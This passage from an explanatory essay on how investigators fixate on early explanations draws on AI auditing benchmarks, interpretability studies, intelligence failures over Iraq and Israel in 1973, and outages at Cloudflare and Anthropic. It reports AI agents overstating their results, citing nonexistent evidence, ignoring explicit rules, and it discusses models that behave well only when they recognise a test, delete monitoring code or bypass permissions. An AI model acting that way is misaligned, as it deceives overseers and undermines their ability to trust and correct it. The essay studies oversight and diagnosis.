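GPT-5 then read 3,073 records of the models' reasoning and labeled the mistakes. It was told to flag "premature commitment" when a model fixed on one hypothesis early and failed to list or explore other plausible ones (as a rule of thumb, fewer than two reasonable alternatives). A separate label, "failure to update", applied when a model kept a claim that later evidence contradicted. This second label is closer to frame fixation.

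| Mistake | Single pass | One step at a time | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Failure to update | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |

The low figures for the single pass don't show that it prevents either mistake. GPT-5 could flag premature commitment only if the model had an opportunity to explore, and a model that receives all its evidence at once has no later evidence to ignore. Of the other two methods, models that planned first committed prematurely somewhat less often but failed to update more than twice as often. A plan may encourage a model to consider several causes but also make it slower to drop a claim the plan depends on. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two smallest models often broke down when they had to plan first.

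Premature commitment was consistently more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+, and less common in Alibaba's Qwen models. Llama 3.2 was the smallest of the six models and Command R+ was the largest, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Riddell and colleagues suggest that a model's training may matter more than the procedure it follows.

Models that committed too soon were at least 45% less likely to be right about the location of the fault, its type, or both. Failure to update was about as strongly associated with wrong answers. This doesn't establish that either mistake caused the errors, since a difficult failure could produce both a narrow search and a wrong answer. The instructions to GPT-5 also describe the correct answer as background information. GPT-5 was told not to flag a mistake just because the model was wrong, but knowing the outcome may still have made it notice more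 flaws in failed investigations.

As in AuditBench, more evidence sometimes led to worse explanations. When the researchers removed alerts about calls between services, the models' explanations often improved. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models had tended to focus on them and neglect other connections, such as which services shared a machine.

Even the best model included the correct diagnosis among its three explanations in only 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these rates are a poor guide to how often those models would commit to an explanation too early.

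### CHIVE and the limits of a convincing explanation

AuditBench agents had to discover what was odd about a model, whereas investigators looking into an incident usually know what the model did and want to know why. CHIVE, the system from *Would this change your answer?*, tries to answer that question in four steps.

1. It runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
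2. An investigator model looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing it.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt, collects fresh responses and measures how often the behavior occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8.

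In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function for generating random numbers. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the investigator agent renamed them "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

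CHIVE has some protection against fixation. The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the agent can't redefine the behavior to suit its theory. The instructions also require the agent to refute the main competing hypotheses as well as confirm its own. The final check is only partly independent, because Claude Opus 4.6 both investigated and judged. A fresh copy of the model isn't committed to the first copy's explanation, but it may find the same weak arguments convincing.

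The researchers describe CHIVE's explanations as often compelling, but they don't treat them as ground truth, because many are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes. They rely instead on the measured results of the experiments. In the Gemma case, changing the names nearly eliminated the error. The explanation that Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic is plausible, but it is an inference from that result.

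In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to explain their own behavior, using CHIVE's explanations as examples. They then gave the new explanations to other models that were predicting the effects of prompt edits. This helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The researchers also used CHIVE to test whether interpretability tools help explain behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would substantially change the behavior, and asked how likely it was to be true. Some copies of Opus could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target's internal activity. One tool answers questions about that activity, another describes it in ordinary language, and the third breaks it down into labeled features.

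None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers scored each predictor by the chance that it would rate a random true claim above a random false one. With Gemma as the target, adding a tool changed this chance by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across the settings they tried, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. They got the same overall result with a second target and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none.

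Opus did use the tools' output. On the Gemma error, one tool described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But such successes were offset by cases where a tool missed the relevant information or misled Opus. The tools usually described both the edited feature of the prompt and the behavior, which Opus could already see in the transcript, but their output almost never linked the two as cause and effect. In an analysis of the tool that writes descriptions, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had changed the behavior.

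This seems to conflict with the hidden-goal exercise, where Anthropic found that interpretability tools were among the keys to success. The results may differ because the behavior in that exercise was planted. Narrow training to plant a behavior often leaves traces of something absent from the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary feature of the prompt that doesn't stand out.

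Researchers also disagree about what investigators most need help with. Sheshadri and colleagues say that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. *Would this change your answer?* argues nearly the opposite for behavior that investigators have already seen. Its researchers took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested a cause, described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and asked for five hypotheses. The published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts for every combination of case and model.

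The two positions are compatible, because an AuditBench agent must first discover that a model favors Russia, while the engineer investigating the deleted code already knows what happened. Her situation is closer to the four published cases. In one of them, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Claude Opus 4.5 put this cause first in 3 of 10 attempts and among its first three in 6. An agent that pursued only its first idea would often have missed an explanation it could propose. But four cases are too few to settle the question, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

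The CHIVE paper lists several limits on its negative result. The test is a proxy, since anyone who can rerun the model can try the edit directly. Companies mostly use interpretability tools where no such check is available, for example to find out whether a model secretly suspected it was being tested. Most of the behaviors were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and more sophisticated behavior might leave clearer internal signs. The test covered only tools that read internal activity, not tools that alter it. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could have done, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

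Investigators also often use these tools to find out what a model believed rather than what caused its behavior. *Would this change your answer?* points out that the two are hard to separate. If a tool indicates that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate, that is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back. The researchers still consider the tools valuable but say causal claims based on them should count only as suggestive evidence. That caution applies to the readings of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's September assessment.

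### First attempts and overstated findings in newer models

Later in 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested some of the strongest models on other kinds of research work. In one test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. METR's investigators had used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the Hugging Face transcripts.

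The models' write-ups overstated these results. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is also a fair warning about AI-written incident reports. Epoch AI could check the write-ups against a measured gain, but there is usually no such measurement for checking an explanation of why a model misbehaved.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested met its standard for its own employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and, like METR's analysis agents, struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

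Neither study tested models on diagnosing another model's behavior. Relying on a first attempt may come from the same tendency as keeping a first hypothesis, or the models may just have stopped working too soon. Either way, a model that prefers its own work may not be a reliable reviewer of its own explanation.

Telling an agent to explore more may not be enough to change this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about a study published in July 2026, describes agents that tried to answer the same questions as two unpublished research projects. The agents ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring and how often to get reviews from AI tools. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

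### What the final report leaves out

Someone who reads only an agent's final report can't tell where its explanation came from. If an AuditBench agent reported sycophancy in the increasingly enthusiastic model, it could quote real, gushing replies. The reader wouldn't know that the agent had already seen a more accurate description and misread it. She also wouldn't know that an agent had taken its hypothesis from Petri's summaries and then hardly questioned the target itself.

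She also can't see which tests the agent planned but never ran, or how many other runs reached different conclusions. If a company runs ten agents and circulates only the most persuasive report, she may not be able to tell whether the other nine agreed. The report may also cite evidence that doesn't exist. In the cloud study, GPT-5 found that models had cited nonexistent alerts or other data in nearly half of the records it read.

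An agent can have the same problems even when its conclusion is correct. Haklay and colleagues scored their agent by comparing its explanations with those in six published analyses, and it appeared competitive with the human experts. But the underlying model showed signs of having memorized at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial cues, so the agent's experiments may have contributed little to those answers. If an agent had relied on memory, it could not do the same with a new incident, and its reports on the old cases would not show that it had.

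The published answers were not always reliable either. Human researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that this was its main focus in only 42% of them. An agent scored against the published answer could therefore lose points for noticing that the answer was doubtful.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by how the researcher or agent did the work, as well as by the write-up. This is easier with agents than with people, because agents leave behind their plans, intermediate logs and prompts. In the paper's tests, AI and human evaluators reproduced the work and checked whether the findings generalized.

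Readers can use an investigation's log to answer many of the questions its report leaves open. But the log may be far too long for anyone to read, and the agent's stated reasons for a test may not be its real ones. The tool calls and their results are more reliable. Readers can use them to check whether the agent ever ran a test that could have counted against its first hypothesis, without trusting any of its reasoning.

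## How intelligence agencies held on to wrong explanations

Trained professionals with large budgets can also go years without testing their first hypothesis. Between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies produced no analysis of whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his banned weapons. He had destroyed them in 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry that reported to the president in 2005, examines how the agencies came to state in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

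In 1973 Israeli military intelligence made the opposite mistake when it found harmless explanations for Egypt and Syria's preparations for war. Investigators can make similar mistakes with a model, by wrongly blaming it, as in the American case, or by wrongly clearing it, as in the Israeli one.

### How Iraq's cooperation came to look like concealment

American analysts had good reason to distrust Iraq. In November 1990 they estimated that it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a large one and trying several ways of enriching uranium. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2011) describes the effect on them as overlearning. People who have been badly wrong take such care not to repeat the mistake that they tend to make the opposite one.

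In passages reproduced by Time, *Misreading Intentions*, an internal CIA study from January 2006, describes how Iraq's leaders panicked when United Nations inspections proved more intrusive than they had expected. They secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence that it had existed. This left them without the records they would later need to prove that they had disarmed. The study is 16 pages long, according to Pincus (2012), and the government removed whole sections before releasing it.

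Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a central figure in Iraq's weapons programs, defected in 1995. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it released documents it had long hidden and began to cooperate more. The CIA later judged this a real change of strategy. In a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), it concluded that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate, and that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed.

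At the time, the disclosures had the opposite effect and "reinvigorated the hunt for concealed WMD", according to the CIA study quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?* Iraqi leaders found that revealing more brought them more suspicion. They became more convinced that the inspections were political and would never lead to the end of sanctions, which gave them less reason to cooperate.

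The documents were good evidence that Iraq had lied before 1995 but much weaker evidence that it was still lying, because a government might hand over papers whether it was disclosing everything or giving up a little to protect the rest. Kamel told interviewers that the old chemical and biological stocks were gone and the programs were moribund, but the public heard that he had said the opposite. Jervis points out that the analysts paid little attention to Kamel's actual testimony, and that the later inquiries didn't examine why.

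The analysts were right that Saddam was still deceiving people, but they misunderstood his reasons. He was hiding weakness, because he wanted to be rid of the sanctions without letting Iran know that he had disarmed. According to CBS News, he also assumed that the CIA was good enough to discover the truth anyway.

### When nothing could count against the theory

Once analysts assumed that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons, they could explain any failure to find them. Jervis quotes a CIA memo about Iraq's supposed biological weapons factories, which argued that years of fruitless searches by inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". The agencies' main source on these factories, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, had made up his claim that they were mobile. When satellite images from 2001 contradicted him, the analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

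Analysts dealt with Iraq's aluminum tubes in much the same way. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and the same material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story.

The Army's rocket specialists could have corrected this, but they reported that the tubes' specifications were too precise for rockets. They didn't know the specifications of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian rocket it was based on, or comparable American rockets.

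Analysts also counted Iraq's use of intermediaries to buy the tubes as evidence for centrifuges, because secrecy fit that theory. They didn't ask how well it fit the rocket explanation. Sanctions banned Iraq from importing such tubes for ordinary rockets too, and Jervis notes that it used front companies even for legitimate goods. The secrecy was therefore about as likely under either explanation, which means its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

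The WMD Commission describes the overall effect as a shift in the burden of proof. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they would have needed specific information from a reliable and very well-placed human source to conclude that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its nuclear program. Perhaps six or seven senior Iraqis knew of Saddam's decision to stop, so such a source was nearly impossible to find. Yet the agencies relied largely on Curveball's word to conclude that Iraq had a biological weapons program, even though German intelligence would not let them question him properly.

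Discounting a failed search is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that a search would miss them 80% of the time. If there are no weapons, the search will find none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8, and one failed search lowers the analyst's estimate only to 76%. Ten independent failures should lower it to 30%. But if the country uses the same trick to defeat every search, ten failures are little more evidence than one.

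Under these assumptions, a failed search can never raise his estimate, because a search is most likely to find nothing when there is nothing to find. He should become more suspicious only if something is missing that an innocent country would be expected to have. Iraq's lack of records was a fair example, because a government that destroys its weapons to escape sanctions would normally keep proof that it had destroyed them.

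Analysts seldom applied the same reasoning in Iraq's favor. If Iraq was building centrifuges, it should have been looking for other centrifuge parts, and if it had mobile germ factories, they should have had safety equipment. Jervis notes that the agencies had no evidence of either. In early 2002 the CIA asked its officers around the world for information about Iraqi weapons, but they were unlikely to report that a well-placed person had seen nothing. When a Senate committee later asked for such reports, the agencies had no simple way to retrieve them from their files.

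### How doubts disappeared between one report and the next

The October 2002 estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons. Analysts had little direct evidence of a stockpile, so they based the figure mostly on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its capacity to make chemical weapons. The estimate added that Iraq had produced much of the stockpile in the past year. That claim relied on satellite images of munitions being moved, and analysts assumed the munitions were chemical. A postwar reassessment concluded that the images probably showed ordinary maintenance and supply work.

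The WMD Commission calls this layering, meaning that analysts built one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The United States had also more than doubled its satellite imaging of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. The analysts didn't know how much the imaging had increased, so some of what they took for new activity may have shown up only because there were more pictures.

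Analysts also lost their doubts by relying on one another's conclusions. One senior analyst recalled that the chemical weapons team had been moving toward the view that Iraq didn't have much of a program. Curveball's reports about biological weapons reversed that shift, because the team reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other. Jervis defends this reasoning in principle, since several uncertain clues can together make a strong case. Here, however, one man's invention raised confidence in two weapons programs, and the estimate didn't make that clear.

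Agreement between agencies could be misleading. The CIA believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy, which knew more about nuclear technology, didn't think the tubes were for centrifuges but thought Iraq's other activities were enough to support the same conclusion. The estimate recorded the two agencies as agreeing. A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have had no basis for the conclusion.

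The estimate did contain caveats. It acknowledged that the United States knew even less about Iraq's nuclear program than it had before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the program. The president's daily briefings were worse, because they were short, had attention-grabbing headlines and conveyed little uncertainty. Repeated reports on one topic looked like growing confirmation even when they all came from one source.

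Readers often couldn't tell how many sources there were. The CIA didn't make clear whether a series of reports came from one person or several, and allied services shared conclusions without identifying their sources. Information from another known fabricator stayed in use because the agency that had distributed it never recalled it. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told him.

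The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments, though many people blame it for these errors. Jervis, who had at first disagreed with the commission, now largely agrees. But he thinks parts of the intelligence community stopped asking questions once war seemed certain. One man objected to the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, and his boss replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said.

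### Israel's conception

INSS (2025), published by an Israeli national security research institute, groups the 1973 Yom Kippur War with Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and China's attack in Korea as surprises in which analysts had reliable intelligence but misinterpreted it. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, similarly concludes that the Israelis gave more weight to a preconception than to ample evidence of an attack.

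The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, examined this preconception, which Israelis call "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

The conception was specific enough to test against the warning signs, but officers used it to interpret them instead. They thought the Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal were on an exercise, and that the Syrian build-up was a precaution because Israel had recently shot down Syrian aircraft. When the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries, some Israelis became alarmed, but military intelligence still rated war as unlikely the day before it began. It had become more confident after a false alarm that spring, when Israel prepared for an attack that military intelligence considered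 improbable and none came.

The conception failed because it assumed that Egypt would fight only if it could win control of the air. Jervis explains that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to convince Israel that things could not continue as they were and to bring in the United States as a broker, and that he didn't need a great military victory to do so. As with Iraq after 1995, analysts understood reasonably well how a government used to think but missed that its thinking had changed.

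Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003) argue in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* that some leading intelligence officers held on to the accepted view that war was unlikely because they had a high need for closure, meaning that they wanted a definite answer and disliked ambiguity. This is plausible but hard to test, because the evidence that an officer had this need may come partly from the behavior the need is supposed to explain, and the same behavior might have been seen as calm judgment if Egypt had not attacked.

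The Israeli military's inquiries into the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, published in early 2025, describe another fixed assumption, that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The military had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack but considered it unrealistic. The 1973 failure is among the most studied intelligence failures, so knowing about the danger of fixed assumptions is evidently not enough to prevent them.

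### Whether the mistakes were reasonable

Jervis disagrees with the usual verdict on Iraq. He accepts that the analysts were too certain, ignored alternatives and made avoidable errors. But he thinks that even with flawless methods, they would and should have concluded that Iraq probably had active weapons programs. He says the evidence would have been enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

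His main argument is that the wrong explanation was much more plausible than the right one. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had the money and scientists to make more, and had no obvious reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. Parts of the true story would have sounded absurd. For instance, Iraqi scientists wouldn't account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid of how he would react.

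Jervis also argues that judging evidence by its plausibility usually works. CIA analysts rightly doubted reports of a close partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, mainly because such a partnership didn't fit their understanding of Saddam's interests. State Department analysts rightly dismissed a report that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. They did so because they thought Iraq would expect to be caught, not because they had read the evidence more carefully. Nobody holds an inquiry into correct judgments like these, so a reader who studies only the failures will overestimate the danger of relying on prior beliefs.

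Hindsight is also a problem for inquiries. Once investigators know the tubes were for rockets, the match with Iraq's declared rockets stands out from thousands of other details. Jervis suggests asking whether the same critical reports would have appeared if the weapons had been found. He finds that implausible, even though the analysts' methods would have been just as poor.

The WMD Commission acknowledges this hazard and is closer to Jervis than its harsh tone suggests. It blames analysts for never considering that Saddam might have disarmed, not for suspecting Iraq or for failing to discover a decision that only a few people knew about. It concedes that considering disarmament probably wouldn't have led them to the truth, but doing so would at least have warned policymakers that there was another possibility.

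Other countries' agreement is weaker evidence that the inference was reasonable than Jervis suggests. He argues that it must have been reasonable because those countries had different information and reached the same general conclusion. But the commission attributes some of that unanimity to the extensive sharing of reports, and even analysis, among Western services, which means they were partly repeating one another.

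If Jervis is right, the analysts' fixation was mostly overconfidence. The evidence available in 2002 should have moved them from near certainty to "probably", but it gave them no good reason to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. Their overconfidence was still a serious error, because a government might act differently on a probable conclusion than on a nearly certain one. An investigator can therefore be fixated on an explanation even when it is still the best one she has.

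### Suspected governments and suspected models

An engineer who has caught a model deceiving its testers is in a similar position to the analysts after 1991. When the model passes its next tests, she may decide that it recognized them as tests and behaved well on purpose. She could be right, but if she explains every clean result this way, she is repeating the reasoning in the CIA memo.

Unlike the analysts, she can rerun the model under altered conditions. She can remove whatever might identify the situation as a test and see whether the model still behaves well. The analysts couldn't test whether Saddam would have let inspectors go where they liked without Iran as a neighbor. Their suspicion also changed Iraq's behavior, whereas a model in a fresh run normally has no memory of having been suspected. That advantage could weaken if the company trains the model on the results, or if a later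 model reads about them.

Reruns help less if they share a flaw. A hundred clean runs in an environment with the same telltale file name are like a hundred searches defeated by the same trick. If she removes the file name and the model still behaves well, she can still suppose that it is reacting to a subtler clue, but these excuses accumulate, as they did for Joe, the lost student pilot.

American forces eventually searched Iraq, and the intelligence analysts learned that the weapons weren't there. An engineer who wants to know why a model acted as it did may never get such a clear answer, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, so a wrong explanation may go uncorrected.

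A model's past behavior is also a less reliable guide than Saddam's was. Analysts missed the change in his strategy even though he was one man with a long history. A company can retrain a model in weeks, and the new version may stop deceiving people or start to. Engineers who cleared the previous version risk repeating the Israeli mistake if they assume that the new one must be safe too.

Layering could easily happen in a company that uses AI throughout its investigations. For example, an AI assistant might summarize an incident as "possible sabotage". A second system might then receive that summary as background for the next incident and drop the word "possible", leaving an engineer with two reports of sabotage. If the company responds by monitoring the model more closely, it will probably collect more alerts even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

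## How engineers misdiagnose software incidents under time pressure

Engineers who run online services may have only minutes to reconsider an explanation, while the analysts who studied Iraq had years. The engineers usually have to act before they know what is wrong. If a website is failing, they might undo a recent change, send traffic to other machines or restart a server, because waiting for a full diagnosis would prolong the damage.

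Engineers' attempts to restore service can alter the evidence of what went wrong. Restarting a server may bring it back but erase the data that would have shown why it failed. If engineers quickly try three remedies and the errors stop, they may never find out which one worked. Similarly, shutting down a dangerous model may prevent further harm but leave outside investigators unable to test it, as METR was after the Hugging Face attack.

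David Woods, a co-author of *Behind Human Error*, has long argued that people who manage a running system diagnose and intervene at the same time, so one step can both limit the damage and test an explanation. Rudolph's most successful anesthesia residents worked this way, learning from each treatment whether their diagnosis was right.

### Which explanations engineers try first

John Allspaw's thesis *Trade-Offs under Pressure* (2015) is a case study of one outage at the online marketplace Etsy, where he worked. He identified three rules of thumb that the engineers used for diagnosis. They first looked for a recent software change that coincided with the trouble. When they found none, they widened the search to anything they could imagine. Among those possibilities, they favored the ones that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or an older one that had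 been hard to diagnose.

All three rules save time, but the last can easily lead engineers to the wrong frame, because people remember a painful incident whether or not it is relevant to the current one. A single outage can't show how often this happens.

Marisa Grayson's *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* (2020) examines how engineers generated and explored explanations during four incidents at web companies. She emphasizes that engineers often can't see what automation is doing, which makes it harder for them to keep an accurate mental picture of the system. Like Allspaw's thesis, her study describes what skilled people did and has no comparison group.

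Engineers at Meta have described a similar process using many more cases. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that looks for the causes of failures in the company's recommendation and ranking services. The paper draws on several thousand incidents that staff had reviewed. In one recurring type of incident, servers suddenly rejected requests and their programs kept stopping. The cause could be a failure in another service, unusual traffic, a software change or a badly formed request, and each called for a different remedy.

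The responders formed competing explanations and chose observations that could distinguish between them, rather than working through a fixed checklist. When the same symptoms came back, they could reuse their earlier tests, but the cause might be different.

### Cloudflare's suspected attack

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had its worst outage since 2019. It published a post-mortem the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

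The trouble began with a change to database permissions. A query that built a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection system started returning duplicate rows, and the file grew past the maximum size the traffic-routing software could handle. The software crashed when it read the file.

Some engineers suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, which Cloudflare describes as very unusual for an internal error. The system built a new file every five minutes, but at first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part had handled the query.

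Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of very large attacks that flooded its network with traffic, so another attack came to mind easily and was plausible. Then its status page went down. Cloudflare hosted the page entirely outside its own network, so an internal fault should not have affected it. Some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both the network and the status page.

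The failure of the status page turned out to be a coincidence. It was probably weaker evidence of an attack than it looked, since people rush to a status page whenever a large service goes down, and any major outage could strain the page. At the time it must have seemed like strong evidence, because two independent systems rarely fail together by chance.

The table shows how the response unfolded.

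| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers begin changing the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | The team investigates Workers KV, a data-storage service, and tries to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts |
| 13:05 | The team makes Workers KV and a login service bypass the main routing software, and errors fall |
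| 13:37 | The team is confident that the bot-detection file is the trigger and works on restoring an older version |
| 14:24 | The team stops new files from spreading and successfully tests the older one |
| 14:30 | The older file is in place worldwide and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare doesn't say when the team abandoned the attack theory, or identify a single observation that ended it. The oddest evidence for the theory was that the network kept recovering. The recoveries stopped once the whole database had the new permissions, because every file was then bad. By 13:37, about two hours after the first errors, the team had identified a specific internal cause.

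According to the timeline, engineers also pursued a different wrong lead. Workers KV was failing only because it depended on the routing software, so relieving pressure on Workers KV could not solve the problem. The bypass helped because it removed the faulty software from the path. It was meant to reduce the harm, but it also tested where the fault lay.

The response created new symptoms too. Cloudflare's debugging tools added information to every error, using so much processing power that they slowed the network. After the team restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. Someone who looked only at the dashboard might have concluded that the fix had failed.

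This incident is weak evidence of fixation, because the attack theory was reasonable at first and the team replaced it the same day. It better illustrates how an intermittent fault can look deliberate. Similarly, a model that misbehaves only in some runs may seem to be choosing when to misbehave, when the actual cause is that its requests are going to servers with different settings.

### Three faults that looked like one

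That is part of what happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Users complained that the answers had worsened, but the complaints at first looked like normal variation. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models.

- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first.
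- **Corrupted output.** On August 25, a wrong setting on some servers made very unlikely tokens probable. Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions.
- **A compiler bug.** At about the same time, a code change exposed a fault in the software that translates programs for Google's TPU chips. The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Anthropic named only one cause in its first public explanation, a notice dated August 29 that IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces. The company blamed a rollout of the software that runs the models and said it had already reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1. The dates in the notice match those of the corrupted output in that model, so the explanation seems to have been right about one part of the problem.

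On the same day, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change. At the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 times the original share. By September 12, Anthropic's status page log, *Model output quality* (2025), mentioned a "second issue". The post-mortem five days later described three issues.

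The evidence was confusing for several reasons. Each fault affected different models at different rates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the reports "didn't point to any single cause". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages usually went there too, so one person could have a terrible session while another noticed nothing. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

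Engineers who look for a single cause can make two opposite mistakes. Suppose three faults each produce 30 complaints a day, and engineers fix one, so the total falls from 90 to 60. If the daily count normally varies by that much, they may miss the improvement and wrongly conclude that the fault they fixed was not causing complaints. If they notice the improvement, they may close the case with two faults still active. An investigator who removes one of several causes of a model's behavior could make either mistake.

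The compiler bug also shows how engineers can keep believing an incomplete explanation because a remedy worked. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem that occasionally made the model lose a token. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, whose effects varied with unrelated operations and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

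Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in spring 2026, three separate changes to its coding tool together looked like a broad decline in quality. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to write less. It had also tried to save computing time by deleting the model's older reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn.

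The model then kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. An investigator who saw only the model's actions could have mistaken this for confusion or even evasiveness, but the fault was in the software around the model. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce internally, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

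AI code review missed the bug before release. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later provided the faulty changes and the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but a person had already selected the right changes to examine, which is much of the work in a real investigation.

### When a coincidence or an empty search counts

At both Cloudflare and Anthropic, the incident came shortly after a change that helped cause it. Engineers have good reason to check recent changes first, as the engineers in Allspaw's study did. But large companies change their systems all the time, so some unrelated change will also precede almost any failure.

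Ghosh and colleagues explain how Meta's responders weigh such a change. If it coincides with the failure, it is more likely to be the cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. If engineers undo the change and the service stays broken, the change is less likely to be the only cause still active. It could still be a cause, because another fault could be keeping the service down, or the change could have done damage that undoing it does not repair.

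If a problem stops after engineers undo a change, that doesn't prove the change caused it if they altered something else at the same time. For example, an AI developer who goes back to an earlier version of a model may also change its instructions, tools and monitoring. If the suspicious behavior stops, any of these changes, including the rollback, could be the reason.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, an empty search result can count against an explanation only if the search covered the right system and time period, had permission to see the data and finished properly. A search that timed out or returned only part of the data does not show that something was absent.

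Suppose the engineer investigating the deleted monitoring code initially puts the chance that the agent was subversive at 20%. She thinks a subversive agent would mention oversight in its reasoning half the time, and a confused one 10% of the time. If she searches the complete reasoning and finds no mention, the likelihood ratio is 50/90, and the chance of subversion falls to about 12%. If the search failed without her noticing, it would have returned nothing whether the agent was subversive or confused. The ratio is then 1, so her estimate should stay at 20%.

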